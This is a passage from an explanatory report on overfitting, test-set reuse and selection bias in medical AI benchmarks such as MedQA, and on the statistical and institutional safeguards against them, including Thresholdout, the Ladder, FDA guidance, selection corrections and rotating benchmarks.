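The Polish comparison shows no clear difference between the specialist exams and the final medical exam. Qwen's score fell by about 35 points on both. As a share of the original score, it lost more on the specialist exams (47% against 40%), but on the bell-curve scale it lost more on the final medical exam (1.1 standard deviations against 0.9). Lasik and colleagues also tested whether models could tell the original wording of exam questions from altered copies. The models' estimated exposure to the questions was no lower for the 2026 exams, which they could not have trained on, than for the 2015 exams.

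The other studies have no such comparison. Cocchieri and colleagues used three benchmarks, but all are public. When "none" was the correct answer, GPT-5-mini's score fell by 22 points on MedQA, 20 on the medical subjects of MMLU and 37.5 on MedMCQA. Each fall is about one standard deviation on the bell-curve scale, so the change seems to have added about the same difficulty to all three.

### Newer models

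Newer models generally lose less on altered questions. In Sánchez Salido and colleagues' English MMLU test, GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 86% of its score, GPT-4o 31% and o3-mini 27%. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did slightly better than GPT-4o on the original questions, lost 53%. Time to reason also seems to matter. GPT-5-mini's 22-point fall on MedQA came at a low reasoning setting, and Qwen3.5-122B, a 2026 model, had to answer the Polish questions with little or no written reasoning.

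Questions with images can also be altered by removing or swapping the images, as a *Nature Medicine* study published in June 2026 did. With these questions, a small drop in score can be more worrying than a large one. If a question can't be answered without an X-ray, a model that still gets it right when the X-ray is removed must be guessing, using clues in the text or remembering the answer.

In a rerun of the study's tests, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 79 out of 100, compared with 69 for the best earlier model. The gain could come from better reasoning, or from practice on altered questions like the training that doubled Llama 3 8B's score. Memorising more of the original questions is unlikely to explain it.

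## Limiting what developers learn from the test set

Once developers have fitted their models to a test set, altered questions give only a rough estimate of the overfitting. It would be better to prevent it by limiting how much developers learn each time they use the test. Every exact score reveals a little about the answer key, and the majority-vote attack shows how quickly that information can accumulate. Computer scientists have designed scoring rules that reveal less, and contest organisers, regulators and hospitals restrict access to the questions, the answers or the results.

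### Thresholdout

In Thresholdout, a method by Dwork and colleagues, a program stands between the developer and the test set. The developer can use the training questions freely but never sees the test questions. For each new version of the model, the program does the following:

1. It calculates the model's accuracy on the training questions and on the hidden test questions.
2. It compares the gap between them with a threshold, such as four points, after adding a little random noise to the comparison.
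3. If the gap is below the threshold, it returns the training score.
4. If the gap is above the threshold, it returns the test score with some noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Suppose one version gets 91% of the training questions right and 90% of the test questions. The program returns 91%, and the developer learns only that the training score is roughly right. Another version gets 95% and 87%. The program might return 87.6%, which shows the developer that this version has overfitted the training questions.

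Without noise, a single test question could push the gap over the threshold, and a developer who changed one answer at a time might work out the answer key. Noise keeps the probability of any reply almost the same when one test question is swapped for another. This property is called differential privacy. It prevents developers from fitting the model closely to any particular question, because the information they receive barely depends on it. Hardt considers differential privacy well suited to adaptive work because the protection holds even when one reply influences the next request, although it weakens as replies accumulate.

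Dwork and colleagues tested the method on artificial data. They generated 20,000 cases, each with 10,000 random measurements and a random yes/no label, and used half for training and half as the test set. A simulated analyst looked for measurements that correlated with the label in the training half, discarded any that didn't show the same correlation in the test half, and combined the strongest into one classifier.

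Since the labels were random, no classifier could truly do better than 50%. With an ordinary test set and 500 measurements, the analyst's classifier appeared over 63% accurate. Thresholdout prevented this overfitting, though the accuracy it reported could be off by up to four points, the size of the threshold. In another experiment, 20 of the measurements carried a weak real signal, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

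These experiments used looser settings than the mathematical guarantee requires. The guarantee allows an enormous number of requests if few of them overfit, but it needs a very large test set. To give an organiser 95% confidence that the replies for 100 models are all within five points of the truth, with a budget of ten overfitting requests, the published formulas require about 55 million questions. Ordinary scoring needs about 1,660 if the 100 models are fixed in advance.

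Thresholdout is also awkward to use with language models. A model that has trained on MedQA's 10,178 training questions might get nearly all of them right, so the gap between its training and test scores would exceed the threshold almost every time and soon use up the budget. The guarantee still holds if another estimate replaces the training score, so an organiser could use the model's score on separate development questions.

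### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for public rankings, where people mainly want to know the best score so far. The organiser announces a new score only if it beats the last announced one by more than a set margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise the old score remains.

Here is how it would work for five submissions to a hidden test with as many questions as MedQA, using a margin of one point:

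| Submission | Correct answers out of 1,273 | Actual score | Announced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,122 | 88.1% | 88% |
| 2 | 1,128 | 88.6% | 88% |
| 3 | 1,119 | 87.9% | 88% |
| 4 | 1,138 | 89.4% | 89% |
| 5 | 1,144 | 89.9% | 89% |

The developer never learns that the second version did slightly better than the first and the third slightly worse. Luck could produce differences this small, and the majority-vote attack exploits them. The developer also gets no credit for the fifth version, even though it might be a real improvement on the fourth.

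Once the organiser has announced 88%, there can be at most 11 further increases, however many versions the developer submits. This greatly reduces the number of paths that the developer's work can take in response to the test. With *k* submissions and *n* questions, the error in the best announced score is at most about

$$\sqrt[3]{\frac{\log(kn)}{n}}$$

The number of submissions, *k*, appears only inside a logarithm in the Ladder's error bound, whereas with exact scores the error can grow like √(*k*/*n*), where *n* is the number of test examples. In exchange, the Ladder guarantees accuracy only for the best score among the submitted versions.

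Because of the cube root, greater precision requires far more questions. Zheng (2015) estimates in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* that a precision of ten percentage points needs about 1,000 questions and one point needs about a million. By that rule, 1,273 questions would give a precision of about nine points. But the rule leaves out constants and logarithms. With them included, Blum and Hardt's formula for 100 submissions guarantees only that the best announced score is within about 30 points of the truth.

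That guarantee covers every possible strategy, and the Ladder does much better in practice. Blum and Hardt attacked it on a simulated test with 4,000 labels, using a version of the majority vote adapted to exploit the Ladder, and the score stayed within the range expected from chance. They also used the Ladder to rescore submissions to the Kaggle contest in which they had found little overfitting, and only a few of the top ten entries changed places.

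*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved the guarantee by adding noise to both the comparison and the announced score. The error then shrinks roughly like 1/*n*<sup>0.4</sup> instead of 1/*n*<sup>1/3</sup>. For 1,273 questions, again ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about six percentage points instead of nine, compared with three for a list of models fixed in advance. Hardt also proved that no method can improve on the original rate if its announced scores always stay close to the measured ones.

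### How developers can get round the Ladder

An organiser may not know what margin to set, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that calculates one. It requires a new submission to beat the best so far by more than one standard error of the difference between them. Suppose a new submission corrects 25 of the previous best's mistakes and makes 15 new ones. Its gain of ten questions is more than the standard error of about √40, or 6.3 questions, so the organiser announces the new score.

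Zheng found a flaw in this version. On a yes/no test, an attacker submits an answer sheet with equal numbers of yes and no, then changes one yes to no and one no to yes. If both changes are right, the score rises by two questions. Because the two sheets differ on only two questions, the required margin is √2, or about 1.4 questions, and the organiser announces the new score. The attacker now knows two answers and can try another pair. A fixed margin of one percentage point would hide such small gains, because exceeding it on a 1,273-question test takes at least 13 more correct answers.

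Extra accounts also weaken the Ladder, because it keeps a separate best score for each one. Zheng's bound on the error grows with the cube root of the number of accounts, so it doubles with eight accounts. A developer who opened a new account for every submission would get a rounded score each time, and the Ladder would offer little more protection than an ordinary leaderboard. Blum and Hardt suggest applying the rule to each place in the ranking instead of each team, which removes the need to assume one account per team.

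If twenty medical AI teams each get feedback from the same test and publish what worked, a team that reads all twenty papers learns roughly as much from the test as a developer who cheats by opening twenty accounts.

Even a ranking without scores can reveal the test answers. Zheng describes an attacker with two accounts who changes one answer at a time and watches whether one account overtakes the other. If a one-question difference is enough to change the ranking, the attacker eventually learns the whole answer key. A safer ranking would show models with similar scores as tied.

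The Ladder is weakest on small test sets, which are common in medicine. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues showed this in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (2016), with simulated data and with brain scans from an Alzheimer's disease challenge. One simulation had only 120 cases, split about equally between training, a public leaderboard and final scoring. They shuffled the outcomes so that none of the 1,000 measurements could really predict them.

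In a simulation, an attacker submitted a separate model for each measurement and noted which one produced the last improvement the Ladder announced. The attacker kept that measurement, tried adding each of the others to it, and repeated this for ten rounds. The final model's error was about 0.4 on the public leaderboard, but on new cases it would have been around 1, about the same as always predicting the average outcome.

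A stricter margin reduced the overfitting. Chaibub Neto and colleagues also proposed LadderBoot, which repeatedly draws random samples from the test cases and reports the average score across the samples. This obscures the small score differences that the attacker relies on, and LadderBoot overfitted less than the Ladder in their experiments.

### Telling developers only yes or no

Feng, Pennello and colleagues, some of whom work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), address the shortage of medical test data more directly in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022). They note that existing methods need immense datasets to guarantee protection. In their approach, a developer who updates a medical algorithm learns only whether the new version has passed, not its score.

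If the organiser replies only yes or no, the possible tests are few enough to count. Over three rounds, there is one possible first test, two possible second tests (one for each reply) and four possible third tests. That makes seven, though the developer will take only three. An organiser who accepts a 5% risk of ever approving a bad version can divide that risk by seven, which allows about 0.7% for each test.

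Ten rounds have 1,023 possible tests, so each gets a false-positive risk of 0.005%. If the standard error of the difference between two versions is 0.84 points, a new version would need to score about 3.3 points above the old one to pass. A single planned test at the 5% level would require a gain of 1.4 points. Most real improvements would fail the stricter test.

Feng and colleagues make this less strict by moving a version's share of the risk allowance to later tests when that version passes. In the three-round example, the share for the second test could double to 1.4% if the first version passed. Some of their methods also account for the similarity between successive versions. In their experiments, these methods approved substantially more good versions than earlier methods did, while still controlling the risk of approving a bad one. But a developer who learns only that a version failed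 gets little help in improving it.

### Reserved questions and withheld answers

Organisers can avoid most of this mathematics by keeping some questions for a single final test. Chaibub Neto and colleagues explain that organisers of biomedical contests usually divide the data into a training set, a public leaderboard set and a final scoring set. The final set decides the winner, as Kaggle's private scores do. Every case reserved for the final set leaves one fewer for training or the leaderboard, which matters when there are only a few hundred patients.

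Medprompt is a prompting method that raised GPT-4's MedQA score to 90.2%. Its designers set aside a random fifth of each of nine public medical question sets and didn't test on these "eyes-off" questions until they had finished designing the prompts. Medprompt averaged 90.6% on the questions they had worked with and 91.3% on the reserved ones, so there was no sign that they had fitted the prompts to the visible questions.

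This is good evidence against severe overfitting, but it can't exclude a small amount. A fifth of MedQA is about 255 questions, which gives a standard error of 1.9 points at 90% accuracy. The average over all nine sets is only a little more precise, because several MMLU subjects have fewer than 40 reserved questions. The check also tests only for overfitting of the prompts. If MedQA's questions were in GPT-4's original training data, the model could have done equally well on both parts.

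Organisers can also publish the test questions and withhold the answers. MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, does this for its roughly 6,000 test questions. But the answers to its roughly 4,000 development questions are public, and many papers on language models report a score on those instead. Withholding the test answers offers little protection if researchers mostly compare models on another set.

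### The FDA's rules for reusing test cases

Makers of medical devices face the same problem when they update software and have few patients to test it on. The FDA covers this in its nonbinding guidance on software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, *Computer-assisted detection devices applied to radiology images and radiology device data* (2022).

The FDA discourages repeated use of test cases because the software may become tuned to them, even unintentionally. A company that still wants to reuse cases should show that this doesn't introduce unreasonable bias, and the agency recommends several controls:

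- The company draws test cases at random from a larger database that keeps growing, and retires cases from outdated equipment.
- It sets a small, fixed limit on how many times it can use each case.
- A "firewall" separates the testing team from the developers, who see only summary results.
- A log records who used the data, under what conditions and with what result.

The log should help establish how often the company has tested other versions on the same cases, including in tests it never reported to the agency. Most MedQA announcements leave out this information.

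The FDA also recommends reporting results separately for reused and new cases. Suppose a program gets 95% right on 800 reused cases and 90% on 200 new ones. The standard error of the difference is about 2.3 points, so the five-point gap would be a reason to suspect tuning to the reused cases. A two-point gap could easily be due to chance, but the agency notes that trends in such results can still be informative.

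*Test data reuse for evaluation of adaptive machine learning algorithms* (Gossmann, Sahiner and Pezeshk, 2018) adapted Thresholdout for evaluating diagnostic software. Researchers often judge such software by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Thresholdout's original guarantee doesn't directly cover AUC, because AUC compares pairs of patients rather than averaging over single cases as accuracy does. The paper extended some of the theory to AUC.

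In their simulations, ordinary reuse of the test set led to overfitting even when developers learned only one overall figure. Thresholdout greatly reduced this overfitting and made the reported results only slightly less certain. The team developed the approach further in *Test Data Reuse for the Evaluation of Continuously Evolving Classification Algorithms* (2021).

The FDA's controls apply to companies that ask the agency to clear a device, but no one has to follow them before announcing an exam score. In *Performance Assessment Strategies for Language Model Applications in Healthcare*, FDA researchers Garcia, Sidulova and Badano (2025) list overfitting and leaked test data among the main weaknesses of language model benchmarks, and mention MedQA scores above 95%. They describe evaluation by experts and by other AI models as alternatives, each with its own biases.

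### Testing inside hospitals

Hospitals have large collections of cases that developers have never seen, but often can't share the records because of privacy rules. MedPerf, an open platform coordinated by the industry group MLCommons, sends the model to the data instead. A benchmark's organisers define the task and scoring method, and each participating hospital runs the packaged model on its own computers. Only the results leave the hospital, and only after it approves their release. In a contest on outlining brain tumours, organisers used MedPerf to test 41 models at 32 healthcare sites on six continents.

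This prevents developers from reading the cases or training on them. It also shows whether a model works equally well at different hospitals, which an average over a single test set would hide. But developers still receive scores, so a team that kept submitting new versions could overfit. A hospital could reduce that risk by applying the Ladder or limiting the number of submissions.

A bigger obstacle for language models is that the hospital needs a copy of the model. Developers of open models already provide one, but developers of the leading commercial models generally don't. The hospital could instead send its questions to the company's servers without the answer key, but the company could then keep the questions and pay doctors to answer them.

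### Why it is too late for MedQA and MMLU

All these safeguards depend on someone controlling access to the test, and nobody controls access to MedQA or MMLU. If an organiser set up a Ladder for MedQA, a developer could still score forty versions of a model privately and submit only the best. Adding noise to the official scores wouldn't help, because developers can calculate the exact scores themselves. Removing the public copies wouldn't help either, because developers have already downloaded them and models may have trained on them.

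A team can limit what it learns from the test set by setting aside some MedQA questions, as Medprompt's designers did, or by having a separate group run the tests and report only summary results. These measures reduce the risk that the team will misjudge its own model, but outsiders have to trust that the team followed them, and they can't undo any exposure to the questions during the model's earlier training.

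Keeping future tests secret also has drawbacks. *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets* suggests that data repositories could hold back part of a dataset and let researchers test their findings on that part. But it warns that counting exactly how often people have used a dataset would require restricting access, which conflicts with the aims of open data.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Physicians found MedQA's faulty questions because Med-Gemini's developers could give them every question and its official answer. If a secret test had as many faults, only its organisers could find them. If the organisers publish the questions but keep the answers secret, outsiders can still point out missing images or ambiguous wording, though they can't check the answer key.

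Readers would also have to trust the organisers of a secret test to treat every company equally, which is a concern after Chatbot Arena's private testing. Independent researchers could test OpenEvidence's website without the company's permission because MedQA is public. With a secret test, they would have needed the organisers to run it for them.

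## Correcting a reported score for selection

MedQA and MMLU are likely to stay in use, and readers of a new result can't control how the developer used the test questions. But they can work out how large a lead luck and selection could plausibly produce. Statisticians have several methods for this, which differ mainly in how much the reader needs to know about the models the developer tried and dropped.

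### Comparing two models question by question

Suppose a company announces that its new model beats the previous best on MedQA by half a percentage point, with 1,228 of the 1,273 questions correct (96.5%) against 1,222 (96.0%). Only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong help to separate them. Suppose there are 46 of these, 26 that only the new model got right and 20 that only the old one did. If the two models are equally good, the new one would get 26 or more of the 46 by chance about 23% of the time.

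This is a paired comparison. Miller recommends it whenever two models answer the same questions, and gives a formula for readers who have only each score's standard error and the correlation between the models' results:

$$SE_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,\rho\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

In the example, the standard errors are 0.52 and 0.55 points and the correlation is 0.5, so the difference has a standard error of 0.53 points. Ignoring the pairing would give a standard error of 0.75 points. Dividing the lead by 0.53 gives a z-score of 0.88. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) describes even a z-score beyond 1 in either direction as very weak evidence, since chance produces one 32% of the time. Showing at the usual 5% level that the new model is better would require a z-score above 1.645, which means a lead of 12 questions instead of six.

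The same two scores could be stronger evidence if the models disagreed on fewer questions. If they differed on only eight, seven in the new model's favour and one against, chance would produce a result at least that good about 3.5% of the time. Readers can't tell from the scores alone which case applies.

Paired tests leave many published rankings unsettled. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, checked whether leaderboards had enough questions for an 80% chance of detecting the differences they displayed. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, 11 of 40 comparisons had too few. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, four of the nine comparisons between neighbours in the top ten had too few, rising to six after adjusting for similarity among questions on the same subject.

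### Correcting for several candidates

If the company tried several versions and announced the best, the 5% threshold is too lenient. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of versions, *k*. With two versions, the seven-to-one result above would no longer be significant, because its p-value of 3.5% is above the new threshold of 2.5%. With 27 versions, the threshold is 0.19% and the z-score has to exceed 2.90.

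Bonferroni works however similar the candidates are, but it is too strict when they are very similar.

The bigger difficulty is that outsiders rarely know *k*, because developers seldom publish it. Even a careful team may be unsure whether to count a prompt it tried on 50 questions or a checkpoint it dropped because of a bug. Public records help only a little. Yang and Chen counted 10,019 submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard from 1,663 organisations. Of these organisations, 68% had submitted at least two models and 3.2% at least 27. The counts leave out any models the organisations tested privately.

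### How many hidden versions a lead can withstand

Yang and Chen's method doesn't require a value for *k*. It finds how large *k* could be before the lead stopped being significant:

1. Treat the published lead as the largest of *k* leads over the same rival, one for each "sibling", meaning a version that the developer tried.
2. Assume that no sibling is truly better than the rival. The calculation makes them all exactly as good as the rival, because that gives luck the best chance of producing a large lead.
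3. Assume a minimum correlation between the scores of any two siblings.
4. Calculate the probability that the best of *k* such siblings would lead by at least the published amount.
5. Find the largest *k* for which this probability is no more than 5%. Repeating the calculation for other minimum correlations gives a curve.

The probability in step 4 is

$$p_k = \mathbb{E}_H\left[1-\Phi\left(\frac{z-\sqrt{r}\,H}{\sqrt{1-r}}\right)^{k}\,\right]$$

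where *z* is the z-score of the published lead, *H* is a draw from the standard bell curve and stands for luck that all the siblings share, and *r* is the correlation between their leads. For a given *H*, the Φ term is the chance that one sibling's lead stays below *z*. Its *k*th power is the chance that they all do. The formula then averages over the possible values of *H*. The siblings' leads are correlated even if their scores are not, because every lead subtracts the same rival's score.

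First place on the original version of the Open LLM Leaderboard had a z-score of 2.61. This would be convincing if the developer had tested only one model. With Bonferroni, it remains significant for up to 11 candidates. The curve allows more:

| Assumed minimum correlation between siblings | Largest *k* | Largest *k*, allowing for error in the other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 13 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 17 | 8 |
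| 0.71 | 30 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 165 | 30 |

The last column is lower because the standard error of the lead and the winner's correlation with its rival are also estimates, and selection may have affected them. None of these numbers is an estimate of how many versions the developer tried. If it had tried 27, as Meta did before releasing Llama 4, the lead would be significant only if every pair of siblings had a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 with the stricter allowance. Yang and Chen examined 12 public model families, and the highest minimum correlation between siblings in any of them was 0.79, but siblings in a private family could be more highly correlated.

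The method requires the minimum correlation rather than the average. A family of 19 near-copies and one very different version has a high average correlation, but the different version still provides a real second chance to score well by luck.

### A half-point lead on MedQA

The half-point lead in the opening example isn't significant even for a single candidate, so its largest *k* is zero at every correlation. Yang and Chen's thresholds show how large a lead would be enough, if the two models still differed on 46 questions:

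| Assumption | Required z-score | Lead needed on MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 1.645 | 12 questions (0.9 points) |
| 27 candidates, correlation at least 0.86 | 2.31 | 16 questions (1.3 points) |
| 27 candidates, correlation at least 0.71 | 2.54 | 18 questions (1.4 points) |
| 27 candidates, correlation at least 0.56 | 2.68 | 19 questions (1.5 points) |
| 27 candidates, Bonferroni | 2.90 | 20 questions (1.6 points) |

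Most of the required lead is needed to rule out ordinary luck, and selection among 27 versions adds between four and eight questions to it. A longer test would help more than a better correction. At the same rate of disagreement, a half-point lead would be significant on a test of about 3,900 questions for one candidate, or about 10,400 questions for 27 candidates with a minimum correlation of 0.56.

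### The leaderboard audit

Most leads on crowded leaderboards lack statistical support. Yang and Chen audited 394 claims on the original Open LLM Leaderboard that one organisation's model was better than the closely ranked rival below it. In 391 cases, the lead wasn't significant even before any correction for selection, and the median z-score across all the claims was 0.17.

The test couldn't distinguish between the models, though they may not have been equally good. With 395 models on one list, neighbours are bound to have similar scores, and comparing the first model with the hundredth would give a very different result. But announcements of a new record are usually based on a lead over the nearest rival.

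Only the other three claims could lose support because of selection. A Bonferroni correction for 27 candidates left one of them significant. The curve with a minimum correlation of 0.56 did not support the other two, and it could not be applied to the claim that passed Bonferroni because the two models were too similar. On a later version of the leaderboard, the fourth-placed model's lead had a z-score of 3.01 and passed every version of the correction at the same settings.

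### Measuring the right correlation

A developer could make a weak lead look safe by measuring the correlation between sibling models on something other than the score used to rank them. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU (14,042 questions) and GSM8K (1,319). The typical correlation between two versions was about 0.90 when they pooled all the questions, but 0.46 when they used the score that would determine the ranking, a plain average of the two benchmark scores.

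The average weights both benchmarks equally, but scores on a shorter test are noisier. GSM8K had 9% of the questions but produced 91% of the chance variation in the average, and the versions also differed most on it. With 27 candidates, the required z-score would be about 2.2 if the correlation were 0.90 and about 2.7 if it were 0.46.

The same thing can happen when medical papers average the six MMLU subjects. If a model is equally accurate in all six, medical genetics has 9% of the questions but contributes about 27% of the chance variation in the average, while professional medicine has 25% of the questions and contributes 10%. A MedQA score alone avoids this problem because MedQA is a single test.

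The 0.46 also depends on the new test covering the same subjects with new questions. When Yang and Chen let the mix of MMLU subjects vary too, the correlation on the ranked score rose to 0.92, because the whole family did better on some subjects than on others.

### When all the candidates' scores are available

A developer knows every candidate's score, so it can correct for selection without guessing at hidden ones. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) gives a confidence interval for the winner's true accuracy, using a method called the zoom correction, which corrects mainly for candidates with a realistic chance of winning.

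Suppose a team scores 100 versions, and five are close together at the top while the other 95 are about 20 points behind. A 95% Bonferroni interval corrects for all 100 and extends about 3.5 standard errors on either side of the winner's score. The zoom correction is almost unaffected by the 95, so its interval extends about 2.6 standard errors. On MedQA at 90% accuracy, that reduces the margin from 2.9 points to 2.2. If no other version scores close to the winner, the zoom interval is almost as narrow as the ordinary uncorrected one. Its lower end can also be further from the score than its upper end, which makes sense because selection pushes the winner's score up.

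Like Bonferroni, the method works for any pattern of similarity between candidates, so it suits models that have all answered the same questions. It will often bring little benefit over Bonferroni for prompts or checkpoints of one medical model. In the method's simplest form, a candidate counts fully in the correction to the interval's lower end unless it trails the top scorer by more than four times the interval's margin. With 100 versions on MedQA, that is about 12 points. Forty checkpoints within three points of each other would get the full Bonferroni correction.

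The method can also list the models that might truly be the best. In 2024 data from Chatbot Arena, Zrnic and Fithian reduced this list from nine models to six when they ranked by win rate, and from two to one when they ranked by the site's main type of rating. For a set of ImageNet models ranked by accuracy, both methods left three candidates.

### Scoring the tuning process

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, estimate how well a whole process of tuning and choosing would do on new questions, instead of correcting one winner's score. Their method, SIREN, starts after the team has finished tuning and fixed a shortlist of prompts. It takes questions that the team didn't use for tuning, splits them at random into two halves, uses the first half to decide how much weight each prompt gets, and scores the weighted mixture on the second. It repeats this with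 ten different splits and averages the results.

Unequal effort can decide a contest between equally accurate systems. In one simulation, two teams had systems with the same true accuracy, about 60%, and 500 test questions. When each team tried three versions and reported its best score, neither had an advantage. When one team tried 50 versions and the other still tried three, the first team came out ahead 94% of the time. A company that tries 50 prompts for its own medical model and three for a rival's could win in the same way.

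In their tests with real models, Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for 11 open models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro. On average, the best prompt's score was 1.0 to 3.1 points higher than the reference value for SIREN's mixture. Most of this gap probably reflects a real difference in performance rather than luck. At the main setting, a prompt that scores 90% gets only about 5% more weight than one that scores 85%, so the mixture is close to a plain average of the shortlist, and the best prompt should score higher. When they compared each method with what it was meant to estimate, the typical errors were almost the same, 0.22 points for the best prompt's score and 0.24 for SIREN.

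### What these corrections can't repair

None of these methods removes the effect of contamination. If the company's model had learned the answers to six MedQA questions that it would otherwise have missed, a paired test would count them as six wins. A longer test with the same share of leaked answers would make the false lead look more certain, because the standard error would shrink while the advantage stayed the same. SIREN's second set of questions doesn't help if the model saw those questions in training. A correction for selection also doesn't show whether one model had more exam practice. Training the models equally could reduce that difference.

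The methods also assume that the developer fixed the candidates before seeing any scores on the questions used for the correction. The majority-vote attack, which breaks this assumption, turned 100 coin-flip answer sheets into a score of 59%, more than six standard errors above the true accuracy of 50%. A Bonferroni correction for all 101 submissions would raise the threshold to only about 3.3 standard errors, so the result would still look better than chance. Yang and Chen explicitly exclude candidates that developers create in response to benchmark scores, and Zhang and colleagues leave open-ended search of this kind to future work.

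### What a medical AI paper would have to disclose

Most MedQA announcements give a percentage and perhaps a rival's percentage, which isn't enough for any of these corrections. To apply them, a reader would need:

- each model's result on every question, or at least the number of questions that only one of the two models got right;
- the number of versions, prompts and settings that the team scored on the test questions, including those it dropped, and the same for the rival;
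- a dated record of when the team fixed its list of candidates and when it first saw a test score;
- the questions the team used for tuning, and the weight of each subject in any average.

The count is the easiest item for developers to supply but also the hardest to check, so Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboard operators also ask for evidence of how the developer fixed the list.

Results for the dropped versions would be more useful still, because readers could measure how similar the candidates were instead of assuming it. They could repeatedly draw 1,273 questions at random from the test, with repeats allowed, rescore every version on each draw, and record the largest error among them. For near-identical versions, this gives a much smaller correction than Bonferroni. A developer that had tried 12 versions would have to publish a table with a row for each of the 1,273 questions and a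 column for each version and the rival. The table would reveal nothing new about the test, because MedQA's answers are already public.

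## Refreshing, replacing and retiring the questions

The best models now score almost the same on MedQA, so even a complete record of every version a developer tried would do little to separate them. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models are so close to the maximum score that luck and mistakes in the answer key account for most of the differences between them. Organisers can then stop using the questions, replace them regularly, or switch to a different kind of test.

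### The retirement of MedQA

Vals AI no longer runs MedQA on new models because the benchmark is saturated. At its last update, on 16 April 2026, the top three models were within 0.15 percentage points of each other. That is about three of the 2,000 questions in its sample, a gap that luck could easily produce.

Vals AI says almost all recent models score over 95% on MedQA, but only 13 of its 95 entries do. GPT 5.2 scored 94.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 92.1%, more than four points behind the leader, which is too large a gap to be due to chance. MedQA no longer helps to choose among the leaders, though it can still be used to identify a weak model. The models in Medmarks, a newer collection of tests, average only 78% on it.

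Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM MedQA*, which covers 13 models and 1,000 questions, also marks the test as saturated. The lab has released every model's result on every question, so readers can make the paired comparisons that most announcements don't allow.

Other organisations can keep using a test after one leaderboard drops it. Five months after Vals AI's last update, OpenEvidence announced its perfect score on 660 of the questions. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reported this as the first 100% on MedQA. Retiring a test may even make such claims harder to check, because one fewer independent tester is running new models under the same conditions.

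### Replacing the questions on a schedule

The LiveClin team replaces its whole test every January and July with questions about case reports from the previous six months. It then scores the existing models again, along with new ones. Answers a model had memorised no longer help it, nor does any luck its developer exploited on the old questions.

Developers can again select models by their scores on the new set, because its questions are public. Wang and colleagues also keep a private leaderboard, with new cases each month, to catch developers who exploit repeated attempts. A model tuned too closely to the public questions should do relatively badly on the private ones.

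To keep the editions similar, the team aims for 20 cases from each of 72 groups of diseases. An AI critic sends the questions for a case back for revision until it judges them all accurate and more than 60% of them complex. This doesn't guarantee equal difficulty, so older models' scores on the new edition are an important check. If all the scores fall by about the same amount, the new questions are probably harder. If one model's score falls much further than the rest, its earlier score was probably inflated. The check can only detect large effects, because with about 1,400 cases and an accuracy near 35%, the difference between a model's scores on two editions has a standard error of about 1.8 points.

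Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues tested difficulty more formally in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026). Their benchmark, BRIE, consists of questions about the past medical records of patients being admitted to hospital, for example, about a patient's last urinary infection. An AI model generated 675 questions and answers, and physicians kept 508 after review. The team then ran the same generator on admissions from 2026, at least two years after the original ones, and used all 1,000 questions without clinician review.

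One model, Qwen 3.5 27B, found on average 73% of the facts in the reference answers on the old questions and 70% on the new ones. Cahoon and colleagues used a statistical test with a five-point margin and concluded that the new set was not meaningfully easier. The model also struggled with the same kinds of question in both sets, such as those that combine several hospital visits. But a comparison using only one model can't show whether models would rank the same way on both sets. A three-point change in difficulty would also be enough to hide or imitate the amount of overfitting still plausible on MedQA.

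*LiveMedBench* changes every week, so two papers that name it could have used different questions. Its developers therefore publish dated snapshots that never change. These make results reproducible, but model developers can tune their models on a snapshot just as they can on MedQA.

### HealthBench, MedHELM and Medmarks

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) describes it as 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own grading criteria written by physicians. The model being tested writes a free-text answer, and a second model marks it. For a message about sudden chest pain, an answer might earn seven points for advising an ambulance and three for asking whether the pain spreads, and lose four for recommending an unsafe drug. An answer that advises an ambulance but also recommends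 the drug would get three of the ten available points, or 30%.

HealthBench Professional, a later test from OpenAI, has 525 cases based on conversations between clinicians and AI models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, about a third of the cases come from doctors who were deliberately looking for weaknesses, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. At the launch, OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0%, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0%, and answers written by doctors scored 43.7%. The Decoder notes that it is awkward for a company to run its own models on a test it built.

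The other two replacements are collections of tests. MedHELM, from Stanford, includes MedQA, but Warner and colleagues say it depends largely on restricted data, so others cannot reproduce its results. Their own collection, Medmarks, has 30 open benchmarks and a public leaderboard, to which they plan to add new models as they appear.

| Benchmark | Who can see the questions | Who grades | How often developers can test |
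|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Anyone | GPT-4.1, using physicians' criteria | No limit |
| HealthBench Professional | Anyone | GPT-5.4, using physicians' criteria | No limit |
| MedHELM | Anyone for the public parts; otherwise people with access to the data | Answer keys; several AI judges for open-ended answers | No limit on the public parts |
| Medmarks | Anyone | Answer keys; usually two AI judges for open-ended answers | No limit |
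| LiveClin | Anyone | Answer key | No limit on the public edition; the organisers also run a private one |

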